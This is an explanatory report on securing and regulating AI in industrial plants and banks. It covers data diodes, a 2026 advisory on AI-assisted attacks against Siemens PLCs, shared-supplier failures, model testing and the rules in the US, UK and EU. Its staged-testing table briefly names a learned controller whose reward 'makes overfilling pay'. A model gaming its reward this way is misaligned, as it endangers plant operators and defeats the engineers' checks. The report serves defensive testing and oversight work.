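CISA prefers an arrangement in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no permanent way back in, which can be implemented more or less strictly. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, recommends that every connection start from inside the plant. But an ordinary connection also carries replies, and an intruder who controls the cloud service could put something harmful in one. A data diode physically prevents replies. OT Security Notes (2026) describes the most common design, an optical fibre with a transmitter on the plant's side, a receiver on the other and no fibre back.

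| Link | What can enter the plant through it | What the plant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Nothing | Remote adjustments, remote repairs, requests to resend lost readings |
| Connection that only the plant can open | Replies from the cloud service | Outside help until the plant opens the connection |
| Supplier access through an intermediary | Whatever the supplier does in an approved session | Immediate repairs |
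| Permanent two-way connection | Anything the account permits, at any hour | Nothing |

A diode could pass the tank's readings to a second historian in a buffer network outside the plant network, and the cloud model would read only that copy. An intruder who took over the model couldn't use this link to reach the pump. But the model couldn't change the setpoint either, and its warnings would have to reach the operator on a separate screen or by phone. A diode therefore suits a model that gives advice, but one that controls equipment usually has to run inside the plant. CISA suggests asking suppliers whether their products can work on site without continuous access to the cloud.

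The NCSC advises against adding a second diode to bring the model's answers back into the plant if software there has to process whatever arrives, because that exposes the plant to untrusted data again. A single diode can't stop thieves from stealing data that has already left, an engineer from following bad advice or a contractor from plugging in an infected laptop. But it does let the plant cut its other links during an attack and keep sending readings to people outside.

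Suppliers sometimes need to connect to a plant's network. The NCSC recommends that they connect through an intermediary that controls and monitors the session, and that the plant enable access only while the job is being done. If a supplier needs two hours a month, access is then open for two hours instead of about 730. The plant also has to restrict what the supplier can reach, because on an undivided network a contractor who connects to service one pump may be able to reach every other device.

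A bank can't put a diode between itself and an outside fraud service, because it needs the score back before it approves the payment. But it can limit what the reply contains. The NCSC advises plants to accept only data with the expected structure and values, and a bank could likewise accept only a number from 0 to 1,000. That would block a hidden command, but it wouldn't catch a wrong score within that range.

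### The 2026 warning about Siemens controllers

In August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and three other US agencies warned that attackers were targeting Siemens S7 PLCs. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA et al., 2026) reports that the attackers were using AI to write attack software for these controllers. The most targeted sectors include manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food. Some of the targeted models are safety controllers.

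The weaknesses are familiar ones: controllers that anyone can reach from the internet, outdated software, poor separation from other networks, and default or minimal login protection. The agencies recommend that owners:

- list all their controllers and install security updates after testing them;
- take controllers off the internet and separate plant networks from office networks;
- require passwords on controllers and more than one proof of identity for remote access;
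- switch off functions they don't need;
- monitor for unauthorised activity, such as changes outside scheduled maintenance.

The NSA and its partners add that the advice is especially important for owners whose suppliers have remote access, because these owners may not realise their controllers are exposed.

The agencies believe the attackers were probably studying targets and preparing for later disruption. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks. The warning is good evidence that attackers are looking for exposed equipment, but not that they have damaged any.

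The warning is about attackers using AI, so it applies even to plants that have no machine-learning models. The agencies say AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time that such attacks require, which makes every new connection riskier. Suppose a connection to a maintenance model saves a plant £20,000 a year, and a break-in through it would cost £1 million. If the chance of a break-in is 1.5% a year, the expected loss is £15,000 and the connection is worthwhile. If easier attacks double that chance, the expected loss rises to £30,000 and the connection is no longer worthwhile, unless the owner can make it safer at a low enough cost.

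Operators need to restrict access to critical systems as well as improve detection. In *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), Benny Czarny, who heads the security company OPSWAT, says the priority is to stop giving attackers a path to those systems. OPSWAT sells products for this purpose, but his view is consistent with the agencies' list, where most of the measures remove or restrict access.

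### One faulty update on 8.5 million computers

Sites that use the same product, such as the Siemens controllers, share its weaknesses, so an attack developed for one site may work at others in several sectors. A shared supplier can also cause simultaneous failures without an attacker.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to customers' Windows computers. Its software tried to read a 21st value where only 20 existed, and the computers crashed. Airlines cancelled flights, and banks and hospitals lost access to computer systems. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff still had to fix many of the crashed computers by hand.

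An ordinary software error caused the crash, not a machine-learning decision. But suppliers can distribute a new model in the same way, and a bad model may be harder to notice because nothing crashes. A fraud model that starts missing one kind of scam still returns a score for every payment, and the first complaints may take weeks to arrive.

Sending an update to a few customers first limits the damage if the update is faulty. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the affected computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 computers would have been affected. A plant that installs updates only after its own tests gets similar protection but waits longer for urgent security fixes.

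Some failures will still occur. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, urged preparation for disruption at many firms at once. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that he stressed the ability to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed. A bank whose fraud model runs only on a supplier's computers can't restore the model this way without the supplier's help.

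### Ten banks with the same blind spot

Suppose each of ten banks has a 10% chance of missing a new kind of scam when it first appears. If their models fail for unrelated reasons, it's very unlikely that many of the banks will miss it. If all ten use the same model in the same way, they will either all catch it or all miss it.

The middle column of the table shows a partial overlap. There is a 5% chance that a gap in a shared dataset makes all ten banks miss the scam. Otherwise, each bank has an independent chance of about 5.3% of missing it, which keeps its total chance at 10%.

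| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average number of banks that miss the scam | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one misses it | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| Chance that at least five miss it | 0.16% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten miss it | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 10% |

Each bank's own risk is 10% in every column, so a bank that tests only its own model can't tell which column it is in. But the difference is large for customers as a whole. If only one bank misses a scam, the other nine may catch it and warn that bank, but if all ten miss it, criminals can use it at every bank until victims begin to complain.

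Shared errors also affect genuine customers. Suppose somebody has accounts at two banks, each of which wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine payments. If the errors are independent, both banks will flag the same payment 1 time in 40,000, so the customer can nearly always pay from the other account. If the banks use the same model and data, both will flag it 1 time in 200. Even separately built models will share some errors, because an irregular income or a new payee can lead any of them to flag a payment.

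A shared supplier can still be the right choice, because one that serves ten banks can learn from a scam at one and protect the other nine. If the shared model missed only 4% of new scams, the average number of banks missing each scam would fall from 1 to 0.4, although all ten would miss the same 4%. The shared model would then cause more harm on average only if ten simultaneous misses did more than about 25 times as much harm as one. That could happen if losses on that scale overwhelmed investigators or made people stop trusting bank transfers, but a model's test results don't measure that harm.

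### How concentrated the suppliers are

Third-party AI had reached 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms, according to a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (Wraight, 2026). This figure measures dependence on outside suppliers in general, not how many firms share the same supplier. The failure of one supplier would do much less damage if 50 companies provided those systems than if two did.

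The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) examines market concentration in five layers of the generative AI supply chain: chips, cloud computing, training data, large pre-trained models and applications. It finds that the market for specialised chips is the most concentrated, and that cloud computing is significantly concentrated among a few global companies. Some of these companies now operate in several layers, so a bank that switches applications may still depend on the same company for the model or the cloud.

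The FSB also finds that concentration and dependence on suppliers appear more common in generative AI than in other machine learning, and that financial firms' use of generative AI for critical functions seemed limited in 2025. A bank that trains boosted trees on its own payment data is therefore less exposed to a failure at a model supplier than one whose investigators rely on an outside language model, although the first bank may still depend on a shared cloud.

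The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (June 2026) describe concentration in models and computing power, with few alternatives, but the survey behind this covered only the workshop leaders' professional network. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (November 2026) reports on a European Central Bank paper that found institutions could face shared risks even if they used the same technology for different tasks. For instance, an outage at one provider could stop fraud checks at one bank and lending decisions at another.

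Authorities can't yet measure the problem well. The FSB surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected monitoring data on AI every year, and none collected it more often. Firms also disagree on whether a model they bought and then modified counts as the supplier's or their own, so a figure like 53% depends partly on which definition they use.

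A bank can reduce its dependence on one supplier by keeping a second, but two fraud services that run in the same cloud can still fail together. The Financial Stability Board also warns that too many suppliers can make a firm's systems harder to manage. A bank can also download a model's trained parameters, where they are available, and run the model on its own computers. This protects it from a supplier's outage or unannounced update, but other banks may have downloaded the same model, with the same blind spots.

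The UK has powers to oversee suppliers that are critical to the financial system, but it hadn't used them by April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The government expected to choose the first suppliers to oversee before the end of the year and wouldn't say which companies it was considering.

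## How these systems are tested, approved and regulated

Operators have to gather evidence on whether a particular model is fit for their plant or bank, both before deploying it and while using it, because supervising suppliers doesn't establish this. For plants, the main official advice is the voluntary joint guidance that CISA and its partner agencies issued in December 2025.

### Deciding what the model must achieve

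CISA advises owners to first ask whether an established method would work. Its worked example is a fictional model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. To count as a success, the model must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, with only "rare" false alarms.

An owner can measure downtime only after months of use, and a word like "rare" sets no measurable limit. A test before deployment needs a minimum recall and a maximum number of false alarms, and the owner should set both before seeing any results. Even with these limits, a short trial provides little evidence of how well a model predicts failures. Suppose four generators fail during a trial year and the model predicts all four. A model that predicts only 47% of failures would have a 5% chance of doing the same, and a model that recommended replacing every generator every month would be certain to.

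### From a simulator to the running plant

CISA recommends starting on equipment built for testing, where simple, unrealistic tests allow quick corrections. The owner then moves to more realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop, and only after that to the live plant for further tests. For a model that chooses the setpoint of the four-metre tank, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the engineers run | A fault it could reveal |
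|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The model with a simulated PLC and tank | A reward that makes overfilling pay |
| Hardware in the loop | The model with a real PLC and a simulated tank | Late readings, or millimetres read as metres |
| Non-production equipment | The model with a small test tank and a real pump | A valve that closes more slowly than the simulator assumes |
| Limited production | Advice only, then control between 3.9 and 4.1 metres | Patterns of demand missing from the earlier tests |
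| Normal operation | Control between 3.8 and 4.2 metres | Drift |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the PLC receives electrical signals from a computer that simulates the tank, so engineers can simulate a burst pipe without damaging a real one. But errors in the simulation can make the test results misleading. The learned controller in the Darmstadt factory performed well during 90 simulated days but badly during three days of real operation. A hardware-in-the-loop test with the same simulated heat store might not have exposed the problem.

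CISA says that testing outside production should be "sufficient", but doesn't specify how long each stage should last or what result is good enough to move on. The limited-production stage in the table is one way to make the move to full production more gradual.

Once the model is live, CISA advises owners to log its inputs and outputs, look for outliers in its recommendations, and compare the expected number of false positives with the base rate of real events. Owners should also set a threshold for returning to non-AI control. In Darmstadt, an instruction to restore the ordinary rules if the daily average temperature shortfall passed 2°C would probably have ended the trial early. The threshold has to depend on a measurement that the model can't influence, because otherwise a faulty model could appear to be working.

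### Why safety standards fit learned models poorly

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 is its counterpart for process plants. Both treat software mistakes differently from random hardware failures, such as a broken switch, whose frequency engineers can estimate. A software mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, so the standards control software largely through how people develop it. Engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code, then review and test the code, using stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels.

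A neural network doesn't suit this process. In an ordinary program, an engineer can point to the line that meets a requirement such as closing the tank's inlet at 4.45 metres. In a network, thousands of numbers produce the behaviour together, and none of them corresponds to that requirement. Testers also measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. A single tank reading can run every line of a simple network's code, so a test can reach 100% coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network handles other readings.

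The standards also call for engineers to work out what a change affects and repeat the relevant tests, which is difficult after retraining because it can change every weight in the network. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

CISA warns that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that international AI standards mostly suit office IT. It recommends three European documents instead, but these cover cybersecurity, so they don't help an engineer show that a neural network will close a valve when it should.

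The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed the problem in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts uses of AI by how much safety depends on them. A network that decides when to shut the tank's inlet is at one end, and a model that can't affect safety, such as one that only receives readings through a data diode, is at the other. A model that chooses setpoints falls in between, because it has no part in the safety function but can make the plant rely on that function more often.

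The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards can fully cover models in the first class. Models in the second need extra methods, such as a simpler system that supervises the model. No known set of methods is enough for models in the third.

ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can impose requirements, unlike a technical report. It has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, and was still a draft in 2025. Without an accepted standard, the easiest course for an owner is to keep the learned model out of the safety function and prove that the conventional parts work, as in the Simplex architecture.

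### How many tests without a failure

An owner could instead try to prove the model's reliability by testing alone. If a system fails with probability p each time the plant needs it, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure probability consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the p that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A single failure during the test raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

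| To show a failure probability below | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 47 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

A plant that needs its safety system once a year would take 3,000 years to show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. Artificial trials are quicker, but those with hardware in the loop run in real time, so 3,000 ten-minute trials would take one test rig about 21 days without a break. An owner who retrained the model every week would never finish, because each new version is, strictly speaking, a new system and the count of trials starts again.

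The trials also have to be independent and representative. Three thousand readings from one overfill count as one trial, and 3,000 variations on a failed pump do not test how the model handles a stuck sensor. If 5% of real emergencies begin with a sensor that reads too low, and the tests include none of these, a model could pass all 3,000 trials and still fail in 5% of emergencies, which is 50 times the limit the tests seemed to establish.

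A bank with ten million payments a day receives 30,000 in under five minutes, so it has plenty of trials for testing a fraud detector, but it has difficulty finding out which of those payments were fraudulent.

### How a bank tests a fraud model

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) describes the usual checks. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

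**Testing on later data.** Holding back a random fifth of a bank's payments for testing makes a fraud model look better than it would in live use. In the burst of 206 small frauds at Coinbase, a random split would have put about 165 in the training data and 41 in the test data. The model could have recognised those 41 by their resemblance to the others, but a live model would have had no labelled examples when the burst began. Training on January to June and testing on August avoids this problem, though the bank has to allow time for late reports of August's frauds.

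**Parallel running.** The bank runs the new model as a shadow model, as described earlier, until it has seen enough fraud to judge whether the new model catches more than the old one. If the old model catches 60% of fraud and the new one 70%, then out of 20 frauds they would catch 12 and 14, a difference that could easily be luck. Out of 1,000 frauds they would catch 600 and 700, which is very unlikely to be luck. A small bank may therefore need data from other banks to judge a model that a large bank could test within days.

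**Independent challenge** means that experts who didn't build the model look for its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve says they need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. Merrill Lynch appears to have lacked the last of these, since it kept its threshold for years after its own tests revealed the problem.

In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 payments a 2% chance of fraud, about 200 should be fraudulent. If 350 are, the model is underestimating the risk, and any cut-off based on the cost of fraud will let too much fraud through. The model could still rank payments correctly by risk, so a test of ranking alone would miss the error.

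A bank's model supplier may refuse to reveal its code or training data. The Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for the bank, or an outside reviewer, to validate the product and monitor its results. The bank can, for example, keep 10,000 past payments and rescore them after each update. If 50 of them scored above 800 before an update and only 30 do afterwards, the bank will see the change before customers start losing money.

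In most cases, the Federal Reserve expects banks to validate a model before they first use it, but it accepts that a bank may urgently need to use one sooner. A sudden wave of scams could create such a need. The bank should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations and consider controls such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

### What changed in the United States in April 2026

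SR 26-2, issued on 17 April 2026, replaced guidance that had shaped American banks' model risk management since 2011. It also replaced a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. The OCC's companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrew an examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The table draws on the law firm Orrick's comparison of the old and new guidance, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

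| | Before | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Meaning of "model" | Included simpler quantitative methods | Complex methods only, without fixed rules or simple arithmetic |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | The rigour of the review matters, not the organisation chart |
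| Comparing a revised model with the old one | Detailed advice | No detailed advice |
| Money-laundering models | A separate statement | General principles only |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Outside the guidance |

The guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion figure if it has many complex models or unusual activities.

The narrower definition has odd effects in fraud detection. It covers a boosted-tree model that scores payments, but not a fixed rule that blocks every payment over £5,000 to a new account, even if the rule wrongly blocks more customers. The status of large transaction models is less clear because the agencies exclude "generative AI" without defining it. Visa's model learned by predicting a card's next transaction, much as a language model predicts the next word, but it scores payments rather than writing text.

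SR 26-2 isn't binding. The Federal Reserve and its partners state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank that never tested its fraud model would therefore not violate SR 26-2, but a regulator could still act if the lack of testing led to either outcome.

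### Flexibility or a gap

One argument for lighter guidance is that examiners and banks had applied the old version more strictly than its text required. Orrick reports complaints that this happened especially at small banks, and the OCC had already clarified in 2025 that it didn't require those banks to validate every model each year. Slow approval also hampers fraud detection, because a bank that needs three months to approve an update can't use it against a burst of fraud that lasts a week. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models, and that generative AI is changing too fast for a fixed framework.

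Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old framework didn't fit language models but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It points out that the old guidance dealt with individual models that each had a named owner, while agents often work in networks where one agent's output becomes another's input. The article argues that banks have gained freedom but don't know which answers will satisfy examiners, who will still ask how they test their agents.

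The criticism is stronger for agents that act than for the exclusion as a whole. SR 26-2 covers the model that flags the £900 payment in the earlier example but not the agent that reads the alert and releases the money, even though the agent's mistake has the more direct effect. The agencies tell banks to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out but don't describe those controls.

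In April, the agencies also promised to ask banks and the public for information about AI, including generative and agentic systems. Supervisors have since become more active:

- By June, they were asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).
- In September, the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, as Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports.
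- Also in September, federal agencies proposed new guidance on managing suppliers. They extended the consultation in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).
- In October, three US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to people who spoke to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

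The OCC (2026) responded most directly to the gap on 4 November, when it gave its examiners a framework for assessing what it calls "super intelligence". The term follows a recent executive order and covers AI in general. The framework lists payments and fraud detection among its uses. The OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic AI because SR 26-2 already covers other models.

Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences grow, however simple the technology. For example, the OCC says a rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By that reasoning, the agent that can release the £900 needs stricter controls than one that only summarises the case.

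The OCC's framework also distinguishes between having a person approve an action beforehand and having a person watch who can intervene. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may consider whether an action is reversible when choosing between the two. It adds that plans for failures may cover outside agents that use the bank's channels, such as those that customers have begun to connect to their accounts.

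But the framework creates no enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster, and it guides only the OCC's own examiners. Banks can use it to learn what an examiner may ask, though it does not set an acceptable level of performance.

American officials still disagree about how strictly to oversee AI in banking. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of AI at smaller institutions (Randall, 2026, *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*). State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies that left agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To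 Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

### What Britain and Singapore expect

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its own model risk principles since May 2024. They cover only banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital, which leaves out many smaller banks. The principles are broader than SR 26-2. They don't exclude generative AI, and under them banks should consider similar controls for important fixed rules. They also make a named senior manager responsible for the bank's overall approach.

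A covered British bank would therefore be expected to consider the fraud model, the £5,000 rule and the agent together. This makes it easier to notice when a change in one affects another, for example when a lower threshold sends the agent more cases than anyone can check.

In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines that would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly include generative AI and agents, with controls in proportion to the risk. It proposed broad principles that could cover this fast-changing technology, while the American agencies left the technology out of their main guidance and returned to it later.

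### How the EU treats the two sectors

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble gives the example of systems that monitor water pressure, but excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

An anomaly detector may be high-risk if its supplier intends it to warn of dangerous levels in the tank. A detector that works in the same way isn't a safety component if the supplier intends it only to find intruders. Factories aren't on this list, although separate rules may apply to AI in the machines they use.

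The Act also classes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but explicitly exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. The high-risk duties therefore apply when a bank's model rejects a loan because the applicant seems unlikely to repay, but not when another model rejects the same application because it looks fraudulent. The right to human review described earlier may still apply in the fraud case.

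Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records, and design for human oversight, accuracy and security. For critical infrastructure, the supplier can generally assess its own compliance. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

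### Which measures are binding, and whether they work

| Measure | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in plants | No |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Not by themselves, but laws, contracts or regulators may rely on them |
| SR 26-2 | No, though regulators can punish unsafe practices |
| OCC framework of November 2026 | No |
| UK model risk principles | Not law, but supervisors expect covered banks to follow them |
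| EU high-risk duties for water and energy | Yes, from December 2027 |
| EU high-risk duties for fraud detection | None |
| US duty to report suspicious activity | Yes |

Most binding rules concern results or particular uses, while most advice on testing models is voluntary. Merrill Lynch, for example, was penalized for failing to file reports rather than for poor model validation.

There is little evidence that any of these measures reduces failures. Neither CISA nor the Federal Reserve gives figures comparing organisations that follow its advice with those that don't. Such a comparison would be difficult because careful organisations may be more likely to follow guidance and may also avoid failures for other reasons. They may also find more of the failures they do have, which would make them look worse.

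The evidence is better for individual tests than for the rules that recommend them. The Darmstadt trial found faults in a controller that had looked good in simulation, and leaving one category of attack out of the training data showed that detectors had largely memorised the others. Both tests found faults that an easier test had missed, but neither result shows how often such tests prevent harm.

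From December 2027, the AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Those reports could give regulators a first count of failures in water and energy. Fraud detection will have no equivalent count because the Act excludes it from the high-risk category.
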